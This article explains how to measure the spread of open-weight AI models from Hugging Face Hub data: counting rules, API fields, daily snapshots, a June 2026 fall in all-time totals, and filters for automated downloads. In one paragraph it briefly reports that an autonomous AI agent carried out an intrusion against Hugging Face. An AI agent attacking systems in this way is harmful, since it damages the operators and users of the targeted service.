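# Tracking the spread of open-weight AI models with model hub and download data

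## What can be measured once a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's models. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, only through its maker's product or programming interface, so the maker handles the requests and can log them to help count users. The maker of an open-weight model knows little about where the files go after they are released. Estimates of how far these models have spread therefore rely on public traces, most of which are on a website run by the company Hugging Face.

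"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also expects developers to describe their training data in detail. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none met the data requirement. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) reports that most downloaded models disclosed something meaningful about their training data in 2022, but fewer than 40 percent did by 2025. This lack of disclosure makes little difference to measuring spread, because weights can be shared just as easily without the training data.

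### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training sets the values it multiplies by, which are called parameters or weights, and a mid-sized model has billions of them. The program that does the arithmetic is usually standard and free, so anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model.

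Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them without limit, change them, and run them privately without an account or any notice to the developer. In 2026, an autonomous AI agent carried out a sustained intrusion against Hugging Face. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of a Hugging Face report, the safety guardrails of leading closed models blocked the staff's attempts to analyse the captured attack code, so they finished the work on their own infrastructure with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This use is publicly known because Hugging Face reported it, but an attacker could run the same model just as privately and would not report it.

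A release is also permanent, because a weights file runs without any contact with its maker. If the maker deletes the download page, newcomers can no longer get the file there, but every copy already downloaded keeps working. Releasing a safer version doesn't remove the old one, whereas the maker of a closed model can replace or withdraw it overnight. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the maker can enforce it only after finding out who is breaking it.

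Copies also appear publicly under other names. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's live *Models* page listed a 40-billion-parameter model called flint with about 14,000 downloads. It also listed a converted copy of flint, uploaded by a different account, Unsloth, with 178,000. That copy would have stayed up even if flint's maker had deleted the original.

### Hubs, repositories and model cards

A hub is a website that hosts model files for download. Nearly all published figures use data from Hugging Face's hub, referred to below as "the Hub".

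The Hub stores models in repositories. Each repository has a web page and a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that specifies the model's architecture, and any other files a program needs to run the model. Its name combines the uploader's account name and the model's name, as in Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B. One model may have several repositories, because makers often upload it at different levels of numerical precision and anyone else may upload a copy.

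The text on a repository's front page is the model card. The uploader writes it, and a good one explains what the model is for, how the maker trained it and where it fails. The card begins with a block of structured metadata that lists the licence, the languages and the base model, if there is one. The base model entry, which uploaders can leave blank, names the model's declared parent, and attempts to build a family tree of models rely on it. Beside the card, the Hub shows a download count and the number of likes from registered users.

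The number of public model repositories on the Hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, a net gain of roughly 2,500 a day, according to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's August report, *State of Open Models* (2026). The Hub's live list showed 3,192,960 in late October. About one in seven new repositories of all kinds in September came from software identifying itself as an AI agent, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary by 凤凰网科技 of the company's November report.

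Most repositories are rarely downloaded. In the August report, 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. The spring edition of *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026), published in March, put the share of models below 200 downloads at about half, out of some two million. Growth alone cannot explain the increase, because even if every repository added since March had stayed below 200, the share would have reached only about two-thirds. The two reports must have counted differently, so it helps to give the date and source of any such figure.

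### Four ways to make a derivative

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. Suppose a laboratory releases Heron, an invented language model with 8 billion weights. Each weight takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file is about 16 gigabytes.

A hospital downloads Heron and continues training it on the hospital's own discharge letters. This changes the weights slightly, potentially all 8 billion of them, and produces a fine-tune called Heron-Clinic. The fine-tune is a complete new file of the same size, and it runs without the original.

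A law firm wants a similar change for less money. It leaves Heron's weights as they are and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, to a table of weights *W*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. Using the adapter requires loading Heron too, so one person trying it out may add to the download counts of two repositories.

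A hobbyist's laptop may not be able to hold Heron's 16 gigabytes in memory. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, for example in 4 bits, which reduces Heron to about 4 gigabytes with some loss of quality. Much like a compressed photograph, the quantised copy is a smaller version of the original with nothing new added. Hobbyists rarely have to quantise a model themselves, because accounts known as repackagers convert or quantise other makers' models and upload the results. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, of which Qwen itself published only 54.

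Finally, somebody combines the hospital's model with the law firm's, supposing that both have published their work. The law firm's adapter folds into Heron's weights by simple addition, which gives a full-sized Heron-Legal. The simplest merge then takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

θ_merged = α · θ_clinic + (1 − α) · θ_legal

With α at 0.5, every weight in the new model is halfway between the corresponding weights of its two parents. Averaging them can work because both parents descend from Heron, so a weight in a given position has much the same function in each. The method needs no training data and little computing power. Having two parents makes the new model harder to place in a family tree.

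Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Someone will quantise the merge.

### Four quantities under one word

Reports on the "diffusion" or "adoption" of open-weight models tend not to distinguish between the copies people download, the use they make of them, the modified versions they build, and the arrival of a given ability in open form. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen's models had gathered more than 3 billion downloads in six months, and that this had made Qwen "the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model". Downloads count only copies, so Qwen could lead on that measure and still trail in use, in modified versions, or in how early a given ability appears in its open models.

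The download count is the most direct record of copies. It counts file requests under Hugging Face's own rule, and the number of requests can far exceed the number of people. The AI Wire reports that users and their software downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search engines compare sentences, 1.55 billion times in seven months, or more than 7 million times a day. The model has 5,156 likes. Hugging Face's spring report notes that automated systems inflate the counts of small models, which seems the only plausible explanation for a count this high. Likes are no substitute for downloads because they track attention. Only one repository was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes.

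Use means how much work a model does and for how many people, which the Hub does not record directly. A company can download Heron once and serve a million customers with it, while a badly written test script can download it a hundred times without serving anyone. Analysts often assume that downloads reflect use. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, an analysis on Hugging Face's blog, openly states its assumption that massively downloaded models "are those that are used in the real world". This may be a tolerable guess for a broad ranking, but analysts cannot test it with the Hub's data alone.

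OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, provides some evidence of use by publishing how many tokens (fragments of text) each model processes, though the counts cover only its own customers. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalog of open-weight models, lists downloads, scores on an index of ability, and OpenRouter tokens in separate columns. In early September 2026, its entry for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads and an ability score of 48.6, but the OpenRouter column was blank.

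Modification can be measured by counting the repositories that name a given model as their parent. A modified model is better evidence of serious interest than a download, because someone had to do the work of making it. But the count includes only what people choose to publish. The hospital in the example would almost certainly keep Heron-Clinic private, so the Hub would show only the original download.

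The date an ability becomes openly available doesn't depend on a model's popularity. If a closed model can find a certain class of software flaw, the relevant date is the first day anyone can download a model that does it equally well, even if few people do. The Hub records the upload date, but evidence of the ability has to come from test scores gathered elsewhere. The delay between the closed model and the downloadable one is the capability lag, which Mozilla, citing the research institute Epoch AI, puts at about four months on average. Download rankings are nearly useless for estimating this lag. When Hugging Face compiled its August report, no model published in 2026 had reached the top 25 by downloads, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022.

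### Who produces the figures, and who wants them

Hugging Face's own researchers publish the broadest counts, most recently in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), which appeared on 30 November. They know the platform better than any outsider, but their employer benefits when open models look important. Academic groups have produced longer histories, though they sometimes work with Hugging Face staff. For example, Kaffee, who leads Hugging Face's EU policy work, and Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT, based their findings on a joint study of the Hub's download history.

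The ATOM project, which is tied to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, tracks open models and where they come from. *The ATOM Report* (2026) takes its primary data from the Hub's public records of downloads and derivatives. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in Interconnects, describes the gap in ability between open and closed models as the core thing to monitor. Epoch AI measures that gap by placing both kinds of model on a common scale. Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test what particular models can do and how well their safeguards hold.

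Some governments want to know how far their economies depend on foreign models. Kaffee and Longpre warn that countries which ignore the open layer may misjudge both their dependence and their leverage. Use would be the right measure of dependence, but officials mostly have to rely on downloads and derivatives. Other governments want their own alternative to foreign models. Hugging Face's spring report describes how open weights let public institutions adapt a model to local data and run it on domestic hardware, and how South Korea named five national champions in 2025 to build competitive models at home. Derivatives are useful evidence for such a programme because they show whether developers are building on local models or foreign ones.

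Once a closed model can do something dangerous, a security agency wants to know how long it has before anyone can download a model with the same ability, and how quickly copies and altered versions will multiply after that. The time before release matters most because the agency cannot recall the weights afterward, so it must prepare before then.

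## Recording download counts

Hugging Face calculates the download count on a model's page from its server logs. Loading one model can require dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts only certain file requests as downloads, and the rule for which requests count varies by kind of model. Two counts are comparable only if they were calculated using the same rule.

### The counting rule

A program that loads a model from the Hub requests each of the model's files separately. A large model's weights are usually split into several files, called shards, and stored with a configuration file and a few others. If every request counted as a download, a model in forty shards would look about forty times as popular as a model in one file. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the server therefore counts requests only for certain files in each repository, called query files.

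The download count includes both GET requests, which fetch the file itself, and HEAD requests, which fetch only a short description of it, such as its size and version. A program that checks whether its saved copy is up to date therefore adds to the count even if it downloads nothing.

The default query file is `config.json`, and the server also looks for `config.yaml`, `hyperparams.yaml` and `meta.yaml`. A software library can replace these defaults with its own rule. For models built with Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, for instance, every file ending in `.nemo` counts as a query file. The code for most of these rules is public, and anyone can propose a rule for a new library.

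The server treats GGUF files differently, counting requests for every one in a repository, because each contains a complete model and works with many programs.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, also has its own counting rule. It stores a model as a set of folders with an index called `model_index.json`. The server counts requests for the index and for weight files at the top level of the repository, because some image programs require people to download those files by hand. It does not count weight files inside the folders, because the library fetches them along with the index and the same download would be counted twice.

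*The ATOM Report* defines a download more loosely than Hugging Face does, as any HTTP request to the endpoint that hosts model files. Under Hugging Face's rule, fetching a single shard of an ordinary language model doesn't count as a download.

### Whether the rule has changed

Hugging Face's description dates from October 2024, and the general rule seems to have stayed the same since. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* gives the same account of GET and HEAD requests to query files, as does a reply in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a June 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum. But the rules for particular libraries have kept changing, because people add new ones as libraries appear, sometimes after a model is already public. Hugging Face employee nielsr proposed one such addition to the makers of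 a published model in *Ensure download stats work*.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Kaffee and Longpre's findings, used Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day. A 2026 revision of the paper attributes this limit to Hugging Face's own reporting of download counts. That could be read to mean that the public figures follow the same limit, which would contradict the account above.

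The study's total of 2.2 billion downloads, across 851,000 models and five years, is almost certainly not a full count of all-time downloads. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), a copy of the Hub's public figures from March 2025, lists 2.17 billion all-time downloads for a single model. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* help page, publishers' download figures are also "not deduplicated by user".

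### Three worked cases

Suppose an invented model, Heron, comes in four shards, and one user loads it once with Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running language models. The program requests `config.json` and the four shards. Only `config.json` is a query file, so the count should rise by 1. However, Hugging Face's download software normally sends a HEAD request to find the current version of a file before it sends the GET request. Under a literal reading of the rule, both requests count, so the count would rise by 2. Hugging Face doesn't explain whether it counts the two requests as one download.

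A repackager then uploads Heron as eight GGUF files, each at a different level of precision. A user who clones the whole repository adds 8 to its download count. Hugging Face acknowledges this overcounting but notes that most people download only one file. It is unclear whether a `config.json` in the same repository would add a ninth download. Hugging Face also does not explain how it counts a large file that arrives through several partial requests, as may happen after a broken connection.

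Finally, a company's test server loads the original Heron 100 times a day. If it starts with an empty disk each time, it adds 100 downloads a day, or 200 if the HEAD and GET requests both count. Over 30 days, that comes to 3,000 to 6,000 downloads. Keeping a saved copy usually doesn't prevent repeat counts, because the software still sends a HEAD request each time to check for a newer version. One reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* claims that a saved copy does prevent them, but that is only true if the program skips the check, for instance because someone has set it to work offline.

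| Event | Each file counts once per load | HEAD and GET both count | One per user, model and day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user loads Heron in four shards | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One user copies a repository of eight GGUF files | 8 | up to 16 | 1 |
| A test server loads Heron 100 times in a day from an empty disk | 100 | 200 | 1 |

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads, so the two counts shouldn't share a chart. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as one download. Copying eight files would usually add 1 to the dataset's count.

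The documentation is also unclear on whether clicking the download button on a model's page counts. A user asked about this in *Does download for dataset and model through web UI button counted* and got no definite answer. Under the general rule, it should count only if the file is a query file. It is also unclear how much of Hugging Face's own traffic counts. In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub*, jodiak reported 11 downloads on a private model that nobody had used. A Hugging Face employee replied that the company's hosted service for running models raised the counter, and offered to look into excluding it.

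Anyone who needs a firm answer to these questions can create a small repository, send it a known number of requests of each kind, and check the counter a few days later.

### Two public fields and no history

The Hub's programming interface (API) gives two download counts for each public model. The `downloads` field covers the last 30 days, and `downloadsAllTime` covers the time since the repository was created. The API returns `downloads` by default, which regularly confuses people. In *Model download statistics*, a researcher collecting daily figures asked why the "total" for OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, which was actually the 30-day count, had fallen overnight.

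A program has to request the all-time figure explicitly. In Hugging Face's Python library, the call `model_info("Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B", expand=["downloadsAllTime"])` returns an object whose `downloads_all_time` attribute holds the number. That attribute is usually empty if the call omits `expand`. When `expand` is used, the server returns only the listed properties, so the request should list every property needed, including `downloads`.

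The two fields behave differently over time. If d(t) is the number of downloads on day t, the 30-day figure D(t) is the sum of the latest 30 values of d, and the all-time figure A(t) is the sum of all of them. The change from one day to the next is then:

D(t) − D(t−1) = d(t) − d(t−30)

A(t) − A(t−1) = d(t)

The daily change in the 30-day figure equals today's downloads minus those of the day that just dropped out of the window. Suppose a model has 1,000 downloads on its release day and 100 on every day after that. Its 30-day figure is 3,900 on day 30 and 3,000 on day 31, although daily downloads haven't changed since day 2. Only with the all-time figure does subtracting yesterday's value from today's give the day's downloads.

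Neither field gives past values. In hongrach's thread, *How to track dataset downloads over time*, a staff member confirmed that the API offers only the 30-day and all-time figures. An outsider who wants to know how many downloads a model had last March must have recorded the figure then or find someone who did.

*The ATOM Report* has scraped all-time download totals for every public model daily since early July 2025. Because the scraping started so late, the report relies for earlier figures, back to November 2023, on monthly data that Hugging Face supplied on request for six leading organisations. It removes unusual spikes from this older series and, from August 2025, adds monthly increases from its own unfiltered data. The two series join within weeks of the date when, by the report's count, Chinese models overtook American ones. That date is therefore less certain than the Chinese lead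 of more than 400 million downloads by March 2026.

### A minimal snapshot procedure

The Hub returns its list of models in pages of at most 1,000. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) requested `/api/models?limit=1000` and followed the next-page link in each response. On 28 February 2026 this returned 2,669,509 entries, nine of them duplicates. Listing the roughly 3.19 million repositories counted in October would take about 3,200 requests.

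A workable daily routine has five steps:

1. At a fixed time in UTC, go through the full list, using `expand` to request both download fields and the other properties to be stored.
2. Save the responses unaltered, then remove duplicate names from a working copy.
3. Look up by name every repository that was in the previous snapshot but is missing from the new one, and record whether the server reports it as deleted, private or moved.
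4. Subtract each repository's previous all-time total from its new one, and note how many days lie between them.
5. Add up these differences to get figures for a maker, a country or the whole Hub.

The order of the last two steps matters. Subtracting yesterday's grand total from today's would turn every deleted repository into a loss of downloads.

A repository that appears in a snapshot for the first time may not be new. If it was created after the previous snapshot, all its downloads happened since then. If it was created earlier, it may have been private or had another name, and its total is not a burst of new interest. The 30-day and all-time download counts help identify new models, because they should match for any model less than 30 days old. In the March 2025 copy of the Hub's figures, both counts are 169,234 for Qwen's recently released QwQ-32B.

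| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| `repo_id` | account and model name |
| `observed_at` | date and time of the snapshot |
| `downloads_30d` | the 30-day figure |
| `downloads_all_time` | the all-time figure |
| `delta` | change in the all-time figure since the last snapshot |
| `delta_class` | normal, zero, negative, missing value, error or repository unavailable |
| `created_at`, `last_modified` | the repository's dates |
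| `sha` | identifier of the repository's current version |
| `library_name`, `tags` | labels that help decide which files count |
| `base_models` | declared parent or parents |
| `likes` | likes from registered users |
| `raw_json_hash` | fingerprint of the saved response, to show that nobody has altered it |

Most of these columns come from the reply in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. The library and tags are worth adding because a change in either can affect what the server counts.

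The data is small enough to store easily. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that full metadata for 1.86 million models took up about 500 megabytes, or about 10 gigabytes with the model cards. A tracker can collect the cards separately and less often. It is better to record every model than a selection, because it is hard to predict which obscure repositories will matter next year.

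### The fall in all-time totals in June 2026

An all-time total should never go down, but in June 2026 some did. The person who started the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* ran a program much like the routine above, and posted these figures:

| Model | 8 June | 9 June | 13 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 19,329,213 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
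| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 11,018,594 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 6,288,488 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

A Hugging Face employee later replied that "this is a known issue and the team is working on it", but did not give a cause. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry about the issue between 28 May and 30 June. The forum reply lists possible causes, including the removal of automated traffic, a rule change and a software error, and says that outsiders cannot tell which is responsible.

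No single factor can correct the series either, because the counts fell in different patterns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's count fell by about 404,000 on the first day and then by about 72,000 a day, while Qwen3.5-4B's fell by 376,000 on the first day and then by about 332,000 a day. The true revisions were also larger than the visible falls, because new downloads offset part of the loss.

A negative difference is therefore best read as a revision of the counter. The forum reply recommends leaving that day's download estimate blank and storing the negative number in a separate column. Replacing it with zero can lead to counting downloads that never happened. If Hugging Face were to restore Qwen3.5-4B's total to 19.7 million, a script that had replaced the losses with zeros would record the recovery as 1.7 million new downloads.

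A revision can also go unnoticed when a model's total still rises. If a model gains 500,000 downloads while a revision removes 400,000, the total rises by 100,000, which looks ordinary. It therefore makes sense to flag June 2026 for every model and to break the line at that month on any chart that includes it. Dividing the 30-day figure by 30 gives a rough substitute for the missing daily values, but the same fault may have affected the 30-day figure too.

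### Zeros, missing models and wrong dates

A count of zero often means the server is looking for the wrong file. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a developer described two models that had stayed at zero for months although both had a `config.json`. Hugging Face support traced the problem to a tag, "colpali", and the count displayed correctly once the developer removed it. The tag had presumably made the server apply another library's rule. In another thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer got the counter working by making `config.yaml` a required file for anyone using the model.

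Zeros of this kind are easy to spot when a model has hundreds of likes or several published derivatives. If a count jumps suddenly from zero, analysts should check the stored tags before reporting a surge in popularity. A missing figure should be left blank rather than recorded as zero. For example, the analysis on Hugging Face's blog of the 50 most downloaded accounts found a model from the Sentence Transformers project for which the Hub showed no download figure.

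Repositories also disappear. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 95 of 52,227 repositories, or 0.2 percent, became inaccessible during the study. That is a small share of repositories, but their share of downloads may differ. Anyone who reconstructs download history from today's list misses these models in every earlier year too. Even researchers with internal data have this problem. The 2026 revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* acknowledges that its history leaves out models that their owners later removed, renamed or made private. Daily snapshots avoid the problem from the day they begin, if the record keeps the last known total for each vanished repository.

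Creation dates are unreliable for older models. The Hub began to store them on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every repository that already existed, as Laufer and colleagues confirmed in their data. Google's BERT, released in 2018, therefore appears to date from 2022. The accurate entry for any repository with that date is "2 March 2022 or earlier", and figures such as downloads per day since creation will be too high. Some of the thirteen models dated 2022 in Hugging Face's August top 25 may also be older.

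### What publishers and Hugging Face can see

Publishers and Hugging Face have far better records than the public does.

| Who | What they see | Period | Can they tell users apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | two totals for each public model | the present moment | no |
| A publisher on a Team or Enterprise plan | daily downloads of its own repositories | past days as well as the present | no |
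| A publisher with an Enterprise Plus add-on | every download-related request to its own repositories | not stated | yes, by scrambled identifiers |
| Hugging Face | downloads of all models | since June 2020 | yes |

Publishers on the Team and Enterprise plans can export a file with one row per repository per day. Hugging Face's sample rows go back to January 2021, so a publisher can recover past daily figures that outsiders cannot.

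The request-level logs are much more detailed. Each line gives the time, the type of request, the country and region, the requesting software, and a scrambled version of the user's ID or internet address. A publisher could use these to estimate how many separate users a model has and where they are. It could also compare the log with the rise in the public total to find out whether HEAD and GET requests both count. But it sees only its own repositories, so Qwen's logs would not cover the thousands of conversions that other accounts have uploaded. A publisher could also release only favorable figures.

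Organisations that download models get much less information. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows a company how many bytes each of its members has downloaded, but not from which repositories, and the records are kept for only 90 days. A company has to keep its own log to know which open-weight models its staff have downloaded from the Hub.

Only Hugging Face can count users across the whole Hub. The blog analysis put the Hub's public total at 45.4 billion downloads on 1 October 2025, about twenty times the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted up to August. Much of the difference must come from repeat requests, many of which were automated, by the same users. Longpre and colleagues released their weekly data, which outsiders could not have collected themselves, but it stops in August 2025. Their live dashboard continues with the less precise public figures.

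## Correcting counts for automated traffic, model size and age

Analysts use several filters to remove repeat requests and other automated traffic from download counts, but each filter can also remove downloads that reflect real interest. Even a count of real people would favour small models, which cost less to try, and old ones, which have had longer to gather downloads. A fair comparison between models therefore also requires correcting for size and age.

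### Software that keeps reloading old models

The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically test it whenever someone changes the code. These tests download OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. Longpre and colleagues cite it as a model with many automatic downloads and very little actual use. According to *The ATOM Report*, test pipelines may also use one small model to represent every model with the same architecture, which could inflate the counts of small models with unusual designs even more.

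Old models rank high in raw download counts partly because of automated test traffic. In the October 2025 analysis on Hugging Face's blog, BERT, from 2018, accounted for 64 percent of Google's downloads. RoBERTa, from 2019, accounted for 48.3 percent of Meta's, against 9 percent for the much better known Llama models. Some of these downloads are for real use, since many companies still use BERT-type models to sort and search text, but the public counts don't show how many.

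The strangest case is MIT's sound-labeling model, ast-finetuned-audioset-10-10-0.4593, which was the second most downloaded model on the Hub and accounted for 99 percent of MIT's downloads. Its downloads alone were enough to rank MIT sixth among all makers, ahead of Microsoft and Alibaba. The most likely explanation is a program that automatically downloads the model on many machines, although the blog analysis does not identify one.

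Comparing downloads with likes is a quick way to find such cases. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had about 60 downloads per like, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's August report. The search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 300,000 per like. A ratio that high justifies a closer look at a model, but it doesn't show how many downloads to remove. Useful models can also go unnoticed. Jonatas Grosman, the most downloaded individual on the Hub, had barely 300 followers.

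### Comparing the raw and deduplicated totals

The blog analysis covers the 50 most downloaded makers, combining all of each company's accounts. On 1 October 2025 their 72,423 models had 36.45 billion downloads, or 80 percent of the Hub's public total of 45.44 billion. Longpre and colleagues count 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models through August 2025, after deduplication. The two samples overlap heavily. Longpre and colleagues include every model with at least 200 downloads, so their sample should contain nearly all the models that matter in the blog's.

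Dividing 36.45 billion raw downloads by 2.2 billion deduplicated ones gives about 17, but the two numbers cover different sets of models. The first covers the top 50 makers and leaves out a fifth of the Hub's public downloads, while the second covers 97.6 percent of the deduplicated ones. Scaling the second up to the whole Hub gives about 2.25 billion, and dividing the Hub's 45.44 billion raw downloads by that gives about 20. Seventeen is still a rough minimum for the top 50 makers, because their models cannot have more deduplicated downloads than the whole Hub. Both ratios are slightly too high because the raw data covers about an extra month. However, Longpre and colleagues give the number of unique downloads as 1.7 billion in their introduction, which would raise the ratio for the whole Hub to about 27.

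The ratio estimates how many counted requests the Hub receives, on average, for each combination of user, model and day. It does not show that nineteen downloads in twenty come from machines, because one person can add several counts in a day, for instance by copying a whole repository of GGUF files. And if a machine loads a model only once a day, deduplication removes none of its downloads.

Analysts also cannot correct a single model's count by dividing it by 20, because repeat downloads seem to be concentrated among the most popular models. In the blog analysis, the 1,000 most downloaded models accounted for 77.9 percent of raw downloads. The 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues drew from each week's top 200 accounted for only 49.6 percent of deduplicated downloads. The two groups were chosen differently, but a gap this large suggests that the ratio of raw to deduplicated downloads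 is well above 20 for the leading models and below 20 for most others.

### What each filter removes

Counting one download per user, model and day removes the most repeats, but a company that starts a model on 100 servers in one day adds only one download, the same as a student who tries it once. The result also depends on how Hugging Face recognises a user. If it relies on internet addresses for people who haven't logged in, a university that shares one address counts as one user, while a cloud service that gives every test machine a new address counts as many. A daily job on a single machine still adds 365 downloads a year. Outsiders cannot apply this filter because the public counts contain no information about users.

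Longpre and colleagues also drop models with fewer than 200 total downloads, to exclude those that hardly anyone but the developer uses. This removes 55 percent of the models on the Hub but only 2.4 percent of downloads. The loss is harmless in a study of market share but could be serious in a study of rare models, because a medical fine-tune with 50 regular users, or a model altered to remove its safeguards, would disappear from the data. Models uploaded shortly before the data ends may also miss the threshold only because they are new.

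A low download minimum doesn't keep out spam either. *The ATOM Report* counts a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads, yet spam still caused a spike in its figures for June 2024.

According to Hugging Face's August report, 85.6 percent of models have fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves only about 426,000 above that line. Longpre and colleagues had found twice as many above it a year earlier, even though deduplication should have pushed models below the line. The August figure must use a narrower count of downloads or models, so it is a poor guide to how many models a floor of 200 would remove.

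Longpre and colleagues' third filter, the "Rolling Window Filter", counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. It would remove today's automated downloads of OPT-125M, and it needs only public data, provided someone has kept dated snapshots. They argue that a better or more efficient replacement is usually available well within a year. That is reasonable for chat models but less so for models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A search system uses such a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, and lists from different models are not comparable, so switching models means processing every document again. Many operators therefore have good reason to keep the old model, but the filter discards every download they make after the model's first year.

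The window also depends on accurate creation dates from the Hub. The Hub gives older repositories a false creation date of 2 March 2022, which probably explains why bert-base-uncased has 2.9 percent of all-time downloads in Longpre and colleagues' filtered ranking, level with the model in first place. BERT was more than a year old when Hugging Face's download records began, so the window should exclude all its recorded downloads. New uploads of old models cause a similar error. For example, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, ranks second among models "created" between August 2024 and August 2025.

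The window does not remove automated traffic to new repositories. The filtered all-time top ten still includes repositories called fav_models, misc and dependencies. These sound like stores of files that other software fetches automatically, and it seems unlikely that many people chose them as models.

The window gives very different results without deduplication. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduced a table from Longpre and colleagues' live dashboard, which uses the public counts. The table implies about 6.1 billion downloads of models less than a year old in 2025 alone, nearly three times the paper's total for five years. China leads that table with 44.2 percent. In the paper's deduplicated figures for August 2024 to August 2025, unaffiliated users lead and China has 17.1 percent. The periods only partly overlap, but the contrast suggests that removing repeats can change a ranking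 as well as a total.

*The ATOM Report* uses a statistical filter that looks for abnormal days. If a model's daily counts are sorted from lowest to highest, a quarter of them lie below the first quartile, Q1, and three quarters lie below the third, Q3. The interquartile range is the difference between the two. In the standard form of the test, a day is an outlier if its count exceeds:

Q3 + k · (Q3 − Q1)

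Textbooks usually set k at 1.5, and *The ATOM Report* sets it at 2.5, which removes fewer days. The filter catches a runaway script, but it can also remove the days after a launch, when real interest is highest. It misses steady automated traffic. A server that adds 100 downloads every day raises Q1 and Q3 by 100 each, which leaves the range between them unchanged.

The project applied this filter only to its data up to July 2025, so later spikes remain in its totals. It is unclear how many downloads the filter removed. For the same period, *The ATOM Report* gives its models' combined downloads as "over 3 billion" in one passage and 2.04 billion in another. The filter may account for some of the difference, but the report does not explain it.

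### One series through all four filters

Suppose the invented model Heron has these raw counts over ten days:

140, 150, 145, 155, 400, 160, 150, 1,050, 155, 145

The total is 2,650 loads over ten days. The analyst does not know that 750 of these came from people who each loaded the model once, including 300 on day 5, when a popular course recommended it. A test server loaded the model 100 times a day, or 1,000 times in all. A faulty script on another machine loaded it 900 times on day 8. For simplicity, each load counts once.

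For the statistical filter, Q1 is 145 and Q3 is 160, so the cut-off is 160 + 2.5 × 15 = 197.5. That removes days 5 and 8. For the age filter, suppose Heron turns one year old at the end of day 7, so the last three days don't count.

| Filter | Total | People's downloads kept (of 750) | Automated downloads kept (of 1,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,650 | 750 | 1,900 |
| One per user per day | 761 | 750 | 11 |
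| At least 200 downloads | 2,650 | 750 | 1,900 |
| Model under one year old | 1,300 | 600 | 700 |
| 2.5 times the interquartile range | 1,200 | 400 | 800 |
| One per user per day, and under one year old | 607 | 600 | 7 |

Deduplication works best by far here, but only because every person has a separate identity. If 250 of the people on day 5 were in one lecture hall and Hugging Face could identify them only by a shared internet address, it would count them as one user and the total would fall from 761 to 512.

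The statistical filter removes the script's downloads but also those of nearly half the people, and two thirds of the remaining downloads are still automated. Applying the filter after deduplication would give a worse result. Deduplication reduces the script's downloads to one, so the filter would remove only day 5, when the most people downloaded the model.

An outsider has to choose from the three weaker filters, and none of them gets close to 750. Publishing the raw count beside a filtered one at least lets readers see how much the filter changes the result. Listing the days a statistical filter removed also lets readers check them against launch dates.

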